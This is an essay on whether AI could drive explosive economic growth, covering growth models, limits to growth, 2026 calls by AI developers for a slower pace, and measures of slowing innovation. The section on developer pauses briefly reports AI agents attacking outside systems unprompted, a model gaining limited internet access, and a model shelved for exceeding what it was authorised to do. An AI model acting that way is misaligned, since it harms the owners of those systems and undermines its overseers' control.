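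Whether machines can do every task eventually matters in the slow simulation too. If they can never do 3% of tasks, growth falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. If they can do everything, growth explodes. But the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from GDP during that time which one the economy was on.

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop in one number, F, which is approximately

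F = (h + x/(1−σ))/g

h is how fast people improve at the tasks they still do, x is the percentage of those tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of output. Growth settles at a steady rate if F is below 1 and explodes if F is above 1. F is 0.95 in the slow simulation and 2.06 in the fast one. If machines can eventually do every task, growth drifts towards 19% a year even in the slow simulation, though over a very long time, so Jones and Tonetti mostly predict a delay.

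Weak links also limit total output rather than the technology itself. In the two-input example, A goes to infinity while output only doubles. AI could therefore change too fast for people to follow while GDP grew by 3% a year. Charles Jones stresses in his slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the weakest link delays the benefits, but harm can come quickly because breaking one link is enough. So weak links are a strong argument against a singularity in the economy. They slow the technology only if research has weak links of its own or if the money for research runs short.

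### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed a way to check whether an economic singularity was approaching. In his model, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25, so firms can replace people with machines fairly easily. Growth rises slowly for decades and exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. Nordhaus defined a singularity as growth above 20% a year and looked for six signs that one was approaching in American data up to about 2015.

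| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines easily replace labour (σ above 1) | σ is near 1, but too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
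| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Rising, especially software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

Even the two positive results put the singularity a long way off. In the model, growth passes 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of income. If capital's share kept rising at the recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology would take more than a century to reach 80% of the capital stock.

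Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper, reports that the data contradicted four of the six predictions. The 2017 version rejects three and classifies one as ambiguous. Jones and Tonetti did not set out to repeat the tests, but the data they collected allow a partial update. Capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, close to the pace Nordhaus had found. At that rate, it would take about another century to reach 80%.

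A straight-line forecast like this is unreliable for a process that is supposed to accelerate. The tests also assume one route to a singularity. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up for decades while σ stays at 0.3 and capital's share of income hardly changes, so an economy could fail Nordhaus's first and third tests and still be accelerating. His negative results are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2015, but much weaker evidence about whether one could begin later.

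### Money, power, time and demand

Developers of a fast-improving technology have to pay for it out of the income of an economy that grows more slowly. Tom's Hardware (2026), in "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026", reports that the four companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in a year, from $410 billion to $725 billion. At that rate, their spending would exceed today's American GDP, a little over $30 trillion, in under seven years. Its growth will have to slow long before then unless AI makes the economy grow very quickly.

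Falling research productivity makes this worse, because each improvement costs more than the last. Suppose each improvement raises output by 10% but costs 20% more than the previous one. If the first takes 2% of output, that share grows by about 9% with every step, and the forty-fifth would take nearly all output. Investors would stop well before then. If each improvement raised output by 20% instead, the share would stay at 2% and the process could continue.

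The supply of chips and electricity is harder to expand than software, but it is not fixed. Fortune reported in August 2026 that quarterly revenue at Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had doubled in a year to $96 billion, although higher prices may explain some of the increase. Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026) lists the largest one in operation at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies need years to build power stations and chip factories. Shortages can hold back growth for that long, but they become a permanent cap only if people cannot or will not keep building.

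Nordhaus doubts that energy is a hard limit, because people can learn to use much less of it. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 55 watts for each operation per second, and a modern desktop computer uses roughly ten trillion times less. But computing is an unusually favourable case. Heating a house or making a tonne of steel can't be done with a trillionth of the energy. Even in computing, total energy use has risen because people compute so much more.

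Some steps in research also take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them spent observing patients in trials. If AI eliminated the other four years, each drug would still take six, so the process would be only 1.7 times as fast. Companies could run far more trials at once and get more drugs approved each year, but a researcher who needs one trial's result to design the next would still have to wait. Better simulations could replace some trials, if regulators and patients came to trust them.

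Growth could also slow because people have enough. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that, within a century, people's main problem would be how to fill their leisure. Nordhaus sees no sign that people are running out of things to want. When they have enough of a particular good, such as food, they spend more on other things, often services where progress is slow. This shift in spending tends to worsen the cost disease rather than end growth.

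People might also prefer some services to come from other people, even when machines could provide them. Charles Jones mentions art, music and sport. Many people still pay to watch a quartet play Beethoven, though they can hear a flawless recording for almost nothing. If people also insisted on human teachers, nurses and judges, these jobs would remain weak links however capable the machines became.

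### Could machines replace the weak links?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?" (2021) that machines able to do nearly everything people do could make growth much faster by restoring the feedback loop that broke when population growth slowed. He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance, provided that developers build sufficiently advanced AI. They estimate that widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not.

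Part of their argument relies only on cheap digital workers, not on new ideas. They estimate how much computing a human brain does and calculate that the hardware to match one worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then add workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. However, a brain estimate ten times higher would make explosive growth unlikely at those prices, and the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a high cost today would mainly delay explosive growth.

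Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that limited land and energy need not prevent explosive growth. If machines did all the work, doubling their number might not double output, because the amount of land would stay the same. Using an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculate that growth would still be hyperbolic if each doubling of machines raised output by at least 60%. However, they assume that the percentage gain from each doubling stays constant. If land or energy is a strong complement to machines, each doubling raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, and eventually by less than 60%. Land or energy, rather than human labour, would then limit growth.

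Erdil and Besiroglu find that even partial automation could raise output enormously. With σ at 0.5 and machines doing 90% of tasks almost without limit, output rises 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise for the same values because it leaves the workers and equipment on the remaining tasks unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that all the workers and equipment from the automated tasks move to the remaining 10%, which gives each of those tasks ten times as many resources.

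| σ | Rise in output if freed workers and equipment stay idle | Rise in output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

The same change raises Jones and Tonetti's estimate for cognitive work from 19% to about 78%. The true values probably lie between the two columns, since a programmer can retrain as a nurse or an electrician, but not instantly and perhaps not very well. Growth from automation therefore depends partly on how fast people learn new work.

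Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as their weakest argument. Nobody knows what share of tasks would remain unautomated, and the supply of machine labor for the others may never become effectively unlimited. They estimated that the world's computers in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. The increase in output would also happen only once. A 100-fold rise would mean growth of about 30% a year if it took 18 years, but less than 5% a year if it took a century.

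Robots could remove the human weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work, in which σ is 0.2 and growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fast simulation. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks general-purpose robots will match typical human workers by around 2030. Charles Jones says some work may need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 machines will outdo people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

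His main evidence is the research organisation METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer, and he claims that this progress will carry over to physical work. It might, but a long programming task does not test a robot's hands or its safety around a frail person. He also writes that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. This goes too far, because he expects energy to limit growth next, and σ would then determine how much an energy shortage holds back everything else.

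Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises a different problem with the simulations. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would aim their research at the tasks that hold back the whole economy, because improving those is very valuable. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment instead of with the birth rate. Both changes would make growth faster. But companies have had the same incentive to automate construction, teaching and care for decades, and the historical data behind the model already include their efforts, so any change has to come from AI making those efforts more successful. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth becomes infinite despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads fast enough.

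Much of the dispute depends on σ, which measures how easily tasks that machines do well can replace tasks they do badly. It is hard to measure directly, so economists mostly rely on estimates of how easily capital as a whole replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies with a preferred estimate of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, and Nordhaus could not distinguish the value from 1. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits for σ, because firms can also replace labour by automating new tasks, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute than the tasks themselves.

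They find further support in computers' share of income. When a complement becomes abundant, its price falls so far that its share of income shrinks. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% now, even though firms use far more computing power. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for computers, though Nordhaus found an elasticity above 1 for information technology more broadly, meaning that it had replaced other inputs quite easily.

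Much higher elasticities rest on weaker evidence. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a forum post, criticises an estimate based on the shift to remote work during the COVID pandemic. That shift showed that people could do many of the same tasks from home, which does not mean an economy could do without the tasks that had to stay in person. With an elasticity of 10, a thousandfold increase in the remote workforce raises output 300-fold, but with 0.5 only 1.5-fold to threefold.

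Even modest differences in σ matter. With Jones and Tonetti's values for the slow simulation, the approximate formula for F gives about 1 when σ is 0.3. Raising σ alone to 0.5 gives 1.3, which is enough to make growth explode eventually. Lowering it to 0.2 gives 0.9, and growth would level off at about 7% a year.

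## Limits on steering: social resistance, regulation and deliberate pauses

Even with plenty of money, chips and electricity, an economy might grow more slowly than it could because people hold a technology back. They may doubt that they can control it, or they may not want it. A town can refuse a power station, a government can require years of testing, and a company can delay its next product. Unlike a shortage of researchers or land, this limit depends on people's choices, so it works only if those who want to slow down can get everyone else to do the same.

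### Fast machines and slow control

A speed-up matters only when it is uneven, as Sandberg explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on what he calls time compression. If everything ran twice as fast, nobody would notice. But computers have become enormously faster while people have not, and Sandberg expects computer speeds to rise by many more orders of magnitude.

One result is what he calls a cybernetic gap between the speed of a process and the speed at which people can control it. Someone who reacts too late when steering a boat will turn too far and then overcorrect, so the boat will swing from side to side. An empire falls apart if a rebellious province can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive.

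Control theory makes this exact in a simple case. Suppose a problem of size x grows at rate r if left alone, and people push back in proportion to its size τ (tau) years ago, because they need that long to notice it, agree on a response and act. With k for the strength of the response, this gives

dx/dt = rx(t) − kx(t − τ)

Without a delay, any response strength k above the growth rate r brings the problem under control. With a delay, a response that is too weak lets the problem grow, and one that is too strong makes it swing more and more widely. No value of k works once the delay τ reaches 1/r, which is about 1.4 doubling times. That gives people about 14 years to respond to a problem that doubles every decade, but less than six months if it doubles every four months.

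In the earlier example with φ = 2, technology initially grows at 2% a year and becomes infinite in year 50. If the problems it causes grow at the same rate and a government takes ten years to respond, the government loses control in about year 40, when growth passes 10% a year. The government could do better by acting on forecasts instead of old observations, but forecasting also gets harder as change speeds up.

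Sandberg treats the gap as a danger. The danger of losing control leads to a slowdown only if people see it coming and hold the process back while they still can, or if the resulting accidents do enough damage.

He calls a second kind of gap ethical, because machines can act much faster than people can decide what they want them to do. A drone pilot who stops to consider whether an attack is right is the slowest part of the system, and will be blamed both for the delay and for a bad decision. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves time for a phone call, but only about five between Islamabad and Delhi. Automation only partly helps. Stock exchanges' circuit breakers, for example, halt trading automatically but respond only to the kinds of trouble that someone described in advance.

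Sandberg also suggests that people, organisations and software have a "change budget", an amount of change they can take without losing what made them valuable. The idea resembles Toffler's future shock, which Sandberg cites, and has the same weakness. Sandberg doesn't say how large the budget is or how to measure it. The budget limits the pace of change only if it refills as people get used to each change. Sandberg implies that it does, since he thinks an organisation can survive a gradual transformation that would destroy it if it happened all at once.

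He doubts that anyone could control technology's growth in general, because technology is too broad, too useful and too hard to predict. But he thinks governments can impose speed limits in particular areas, such as delays on stock exchanges that remove the advantage of trading a millisecond sooner.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma for anyone regulating a technology. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built industries and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Town planners in 1910 could have designed cities for fewer cars, but they had little idea how much traffic and pollution cars would bring. By 1960 planners knew, but millions of people already lived in suburbs they could reach only by car.

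Sandberg considers this dilemma partly cybernetic, because nobody can decide rationally until the relevant information arrives. Faster adoption makes it worse if the harm takes a fixed time to appear, as with a disease that develops slowly, because more people will depend on the technology by then. If the harm appears once enough people use the technology, faster adoption also makes the warning come sooner.

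Collingridge recommended introducing technologies by trial and error, in small steps and with flexible designs, so that change goes no faster than people can learn from it. Technology would slow down if societies followed this advice. But the Collingridge dilemma suggests that they often won't, because the need for caution becomes clear only once a technology has become expensive to change.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, complained about slow institutions. He compared politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

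### Do societies restrain trends without planning to?

Theodore Modis, the physicist who expects Kurzweil's sequence of paradigms to flatten, is more confident that societies will react in time. He argued in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that society restrains runaway trends largely without conscious decisions. He gives falling birth rates as one example.

Road deaths in the United States rose until the mid-1920s and then fluctuated around 24 a year per 100,000 people for some sixty years, while cars, roads and traffic laws changed enormously. Modis infers that Americans tolerated this level and pushed back whenever deaths rose above it. Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the car industry, when deaths were near a peak in the 1960s. Modis thinks someone else would have raised the alarm if Nader had not.

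But the level did not last, and by the 2010s only about 11 Americans per 100,000 died on the roads each year. Modis concedes that deaths declined after 1980, where his chart ends, and attributes this to people flying instead of driving. But Americans drove more miles per person in the following decades, so safer cars and tougher drink-driving laws are a better explanation. The earlier stability also depends on counting deaths per person, because deaths per mile driven had been falling since the 1920s. Driving may simply have become safer about as fast as people drove more.

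Modis has better evidence from AIDS. He fitted an S-curve to American deaths up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of all deaths, when many people expected far worse. It did level off near there by 1995. The prediction was good, but it doesn't support his explanation, a "subconscious collective concern". Epidemics slow once they have reached most of the people at greatest risk. Many gay men had also deliberately changed their behaviour by the mid-1980s, about ten years before deaths peaked, and untreated HIV typically takes about that long to kill.

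To predict slowdowns in general from his theory, Modis would have to say in advance how much harm a society will accept and how long it will take to react. Instead he tends to reinterpret failed predictions. In the 1980s he helped to popularise a chart on which natural gas replaced coal, but twenty years later people were burning far more coal than it projected. Modis calls the gap "a source of pressure" that environmentalists express. On this reasoning, the theory is confirmed whether a trend slows or continues, because a trend that continues is building pressure. Carbon dioxide emissions are a difficult case for him because they kept rising for decades after most governments had agreed that they were dangerous.

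### Nuclear power

Nuclear power passed 1% of the world's energy supply in the mid-1970s and then gained share much faster than coal, oil or gas had at the same stage. Modis argues that the protests against nuclear power were a reaction to this pace, not to the technology itself. In his account, the protests brought growth back to a natural rate, and the environmentalists behind them were largely driven by deeper forces.

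However, Modis drew the natural-rate line by analogy with earlier fuels, and it implied that nuclear power would keep gaining share, only more slowly. Instead, nuclear power's share of world energy peaked at a little over 6% around 2000 and had fallen to about 4% by the early 2020s, so if society was correcting an excess, it greatly overcorrected.

Economic problems also help explain why American nuclear construction slowed. "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors" (Lovering et al., 2016) found that American costs climbed steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s, about a decade before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and higher interest rates raised the cost of plants that took ten years to build. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the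 four years before the accident.

Public concern contributed to the rising costs of nuclear plants. Regulators introduced new safety rules while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest for longer. But this restraint came from licensing bodies and courts, which people had set up on purpose. It also varied by country. France had a state-owned utility, standard designs and strong government support, and by the 1990s it got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors. Lovering and colleagues found that construction costs fell in South Korea.

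Nuclear power is therefore good evidence that people can hold a technology far below its physical limits for decades, and Modis's hidden forces aren't needed to explain it. But nuclear power was easy to restrain, because a reactor is a large building that needs a licence, a site and tolerant neighbours, and a utility that gave up on one could burn coal instead. Restraint is harder when the technology can be copied easily and a rival who keeps going might gain a decisive advantage.

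### AI developers ask for a slower pace

AI is one of these harder cases, yet in 2026 many of the people building it asked for restraint. In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modeled on arms-control treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the company really wanted to slow down.

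In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They believed that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Because the world had no way to set the pace of AI development across all companies and countries, they asked the US government to support international work on the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

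Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He wanted a slower pace so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", the same concern as Sandberg's cybernetic gap.

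Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This is the Collingridge dilemma from a developer's point of view. By the time he thought researchers knew enough to use a slowdown well, companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to developing AI faster.

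His plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with other governments, including China's. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a set level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

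Some companies also stopped work. OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training in August, during which it also held back its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' "OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul" (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Reuters' "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) reports that the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

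Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had put off its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to bring its behaviour closer to what its developers intend, and that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, although smaller-scale research continued.

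Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. A few hours after his essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could become.

Outsiders cannot easily check the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes the company postponed something, because it told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Evaluators with access to the company could confirm such dates in future if they were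 free to publish them.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers all this far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), it argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The two sides disagree partly about how hard the safety problem is and partly about whether China would agree to slow down.

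### Competition and politics

Both sides accept that rivalry makes restraint difficult. Sandberg cites a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows each team. The teams tend to build unsafe AI, and the danger increases if they can see one another's progress. Amodei described a six-week delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

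Competitive pressure had already led Anthropic to weaken its own rules. The company once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reports that it dropped this pledge and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that follows such a rule slows down only while it is ahead, so the rule cannot hold back the field as a whole.

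Anthropic's stock market listing in November, which raised $81.3 billion, adds to the pressure. The company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but that its lead also spurs them to race.

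The US government could remove some of this pressure by imposing the same limits on every American company, but President Trump has opposed brakes on AI. The Associated Press article "Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution" (September 2026) reported his promise less than three weeks after the companies had endorsed a slower pace. His administration does restrict AI for other reasons. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models on national security grounds, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order restricts who can use those models but doesn't limit how fast companies build new ones. Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift.

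### What a pause does to a trend

A single delay shifts a growth curve later without making it less steep, so its effect is hard to see. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one index. In "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), it gave a score of 167 to OpenAI's newest model, released shortly after the August pause. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the leading score had risen by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than Epoch's estimate of the recent trend. At that rate, a two-week pause would lower the leading score at a given date by little more than half a point, and a six-week delay would lower it by less than two. With only a few major releases a year, neither difference would stand out. Anthropic's delay also came too late to affect any model released in 2026, including the company's own new models in September and November.

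A wait before every new model does reduce the growth rate. Suppose each generation of models is twice as capable as the last, on some agreed scale, and takes 120 days of work that companies can begin only after the wait. The table compares this with a future in which AI systems have cut the work to ten days.

| Wait before each generation | Doublings a year with 120 days of work | Doublings a year with 10 days of work |
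|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 2.7 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference at the slower pace, but if automation sped up the work, it would take up more than half of each cycle. Such a wait sets a fixed minimum generation time, which Ord showed would rule out infinite progress by a given date. Lawmakers could impose such a minimum without knowing in advance how fast automated research would be.

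Even so, with the 90-day wait, capability would grow about 13-fold a year in the faster case, compared with about eightfold in the slower case without a wait. The wait would prevent an explosion, but change would still be faster than before. In practice, the wait would probably slow growth less than this, since companies could prepare the next model during the wait or continue research with older ones. They could also make each generation a bigger step, so a law would have to limit the capability gain between waits as well as set the length of the waits.

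## Is measured technological progress slowing?

Some researchers were arguing that technological progress had slowed decades before AI companies discussed pauses. Their dates for the start of the slowdown range from the 1870s to the mid-2000s, largely because they measured different things. A count of inventions, a productivity statistic and an index of citations can each fall while technology keeps advancing, and whether a measure falls often depends on what the researcher divides it by.

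### Counting inventions

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, gave the earliest date for a slowdown. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the late Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. This rate rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth.

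Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, each generation would have more to build on, so the average person would produce ever more innovations. If it had a limit, the rate would rise until about half of all worthwhile technologies existed and then fall, following a bell curve. The curve he fitted, adjusted for population growth, peaked in 1873. To estimate the total amount of technology that people would ever find worth its cost, he multiplied the curve by population and added up all the years, past and future. By his calculation, people had reached 85% of that total in 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

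But a bell curve has a finite area, so this method finds a limit whatever the data look like. If people produced 40 innovations a year forever, the rate per person would still fall as population grew, and a bell curve fitted to that rate would wrongly predict an end to innovation.

The decline also depends on dividing by world population. Huebner's fitted curve gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873, when there were about 1.4 billion people, or roughly 23 events a year. For 2000 it gives about six per billion, but the population was 6.1 billion, so the total is about 36 a year. On his curve, the yearly total kept rising until about 1980. Huebner considered population a lenient choice, because average world income rose 9.6-fold in the twentieth century while population rose 3.8-fold, so dividing by income would have produced a steeper fall. His arithmetic is right, but the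 peak moves by about a century depending on whether events are divided by population, so the measure is weak evidence of a limit on technology itself.

Much of the growth in population was also in poor countries, where few people had the schooling or money to invent anything that a historian would list. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that innovators were a falling share of humanity. This could lower Huebner's rate even if technology had no limit. The effect would be temporary, though, since poor countries can educate more inventors as they grow richer.

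The result also depends on which events are counted. Historians can't yet tell which recent inventions will prove important, so they may leave out many of them. But Huebner's source lists 37 space shuttle missions separately, and he pointed out that removing such repeats would make the decline steeper. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that his series correlates at 0.865 with one from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*, so his result is not peculiar to one book. Both lists could still share a bias against recent work.

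A newer and much longer list gives different results. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to find 54,079 technological innovations up to 1999 in Wikipedia. Innovations per person rose in the United States for two centuries. In Britain they stagnated after the first Industrial Revolution, and in Germany they declined after the 1930s. Buera and colleagues compared their counts with patents and found no strong bias towards English-speaking countries. But that comparison covers only recent decades, so it can't rule out that Wikipedia describes recent inventions more fully than older ones.

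*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) collected replies to Huebner from several futurists. John Smart, who headed a group that studied accelerating change, accepted the findings but thought that progress was moving "under the hood", into computing that people no longer notice. Designing and manufacturing a modern car takes vast amounts of computation, none of which appears as an event in a history book. Huebner answered that if chroniclers of technology can't see an innovation, it is probably minor. This is unconvincing for computing, where thousands of small improvements made chips millions of times denser. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested instead tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation. He said that only some of these had grown exponentially.

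Huebner's second measure is the number of patents the US patent office grants to American residents, divided by the American population. It doesn't depend on world population or the historian's judgement. Huebner found that this rate peaked in 1916. In *Creative Accounting*, Bailey (2005) reports that it had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of the peak in 1999, and that Smart's newer data brought it to 95%.

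The number of patents granted to US residents per person has now passed its 1916 peak. The US patent office granted residents about 84,000 patents in 1999 and 144,000 in 2018, when Huebner expected technology to reach 90% of its limit. Per person, that was a rise of almost half, to roughly 110% of the 1916 peak. Nobody can check the 90% figure, because that would mean counting technologies that don't exist yet, but the patents clearly did not follow Huebner's bell curve. This doesn't prove that Americans have become more inventive than they were in 1916, since changes in the law let companies patent more kinds of work, including software.

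Huebner also suggested that the decline might reflect the limits of the human brain rather than of technology, because people receive far more information than they can process. In that case, he wrote, artificial intelligence or tools that filter information could raise the rate again. His counts can't distinguish the two explanations, because a shortage of possible inventions and a shortage of human attention would both lower them.

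### Productivity statistics

A count of inventions gives a better stapler about the same weight as the electric motor unless someone judges their importance. Productivity statistics instead weight an invention by its effect on the economy. Cowen and Southwood (2019) survey many measures of progress in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* and consider total factor productivity the best of the purely economic ones.

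Statisticians calculate total factor productivity growth by subtraction. If α (alpha) is capital's share of income, then

growth in total factor productivity = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Suppose output and capital both grow by 3%, labour grows by 1%, and α is one-third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity, which covers better technology and everything else. Because this is a remainder, small measurement errors can change it a lot. If output really grew by 3.5%, total factor productivity grew by 1.8%, over a third more than measured.

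Cowen and Southwood quote these approximate rates for the United States from Cowen's book *The Complacent Class*.

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | Well over 2% |
| 1948–1973 | About 2% |
| 1973–1995 | About 0.5% |
| Mid-1990s to early 2000s | 2% or more at times |
| After the 2008 financial crisis | Well below 1% |

Productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and again in the mid-2000s. It sped up in between as firms adopted computers and the internet. At 2% annual growth, productivity doubles in 35 years, but at 0.5% it takes about 140.

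The economist Robert Gordon attributes the first slowdown to the nature of the inventions that preceded it. Gordon (2016), in *Comments on Daniel Sichel's Review Article*, calculates that total factor productivity has grown only about a third as fast since 1970 as it did between 1920 and 1970. He credits the earlier growth to "Great Inventions" from the late nineteenth century, such as electric power and the internal combustion engine. These changed almost every part of life, but each could do so only once. After people replaced horses with cars, for example, they could only make the cars better. In an earlier paper quoted in Physics Today, he suggested that the rapid progress of the past 250 years could turn out to be "a unique episode in human history".

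Gordon's explanation fits the timing, including the long delay between the inventions and their effects, but it is much less reliable as a forecast. Someone surveying technology in 1870 would not have known that electricity was about to transform factories and homes, and Gordon has no general method for ruling out another invention of that size. His argument also concerns the supply of great inventions rather than people's ability to find or absorb them, so even if he is right, the slowdown need not reflect a human limit.

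Productivity growth may also have slowed only in percentage terms. In "Additive Growth" (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. The percentage rate then falls as productivity rises, as in the earlier example with a fixed yearly gain. This makes the long decline look less like a failure of innovation, but it would also mean that productivity growth was never exponential in this period, let alone hyperbolic.

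Total factor productivity also misses some technological progress and includes things that are not technology. Cowen and Southwood give the example of a new painkiller that lets more people go to work, where the rise in output is counted as a gain from extra labour. If a hospital buys surgeons better equipment, part of the benefit appears as investment. If a consultant teaches a badly run firm methods that its rivals already use, total factor productivity rises even though nobody has invented anything. New ideas also affect productivity years after their discovery, so today's growth partly reflects research from decades ago. These faults would not create a false slowdown if they stayed the same size, but Cowen and Southwood acknowledge that they may have grown as more ideas became embodied in education, software and equipment.

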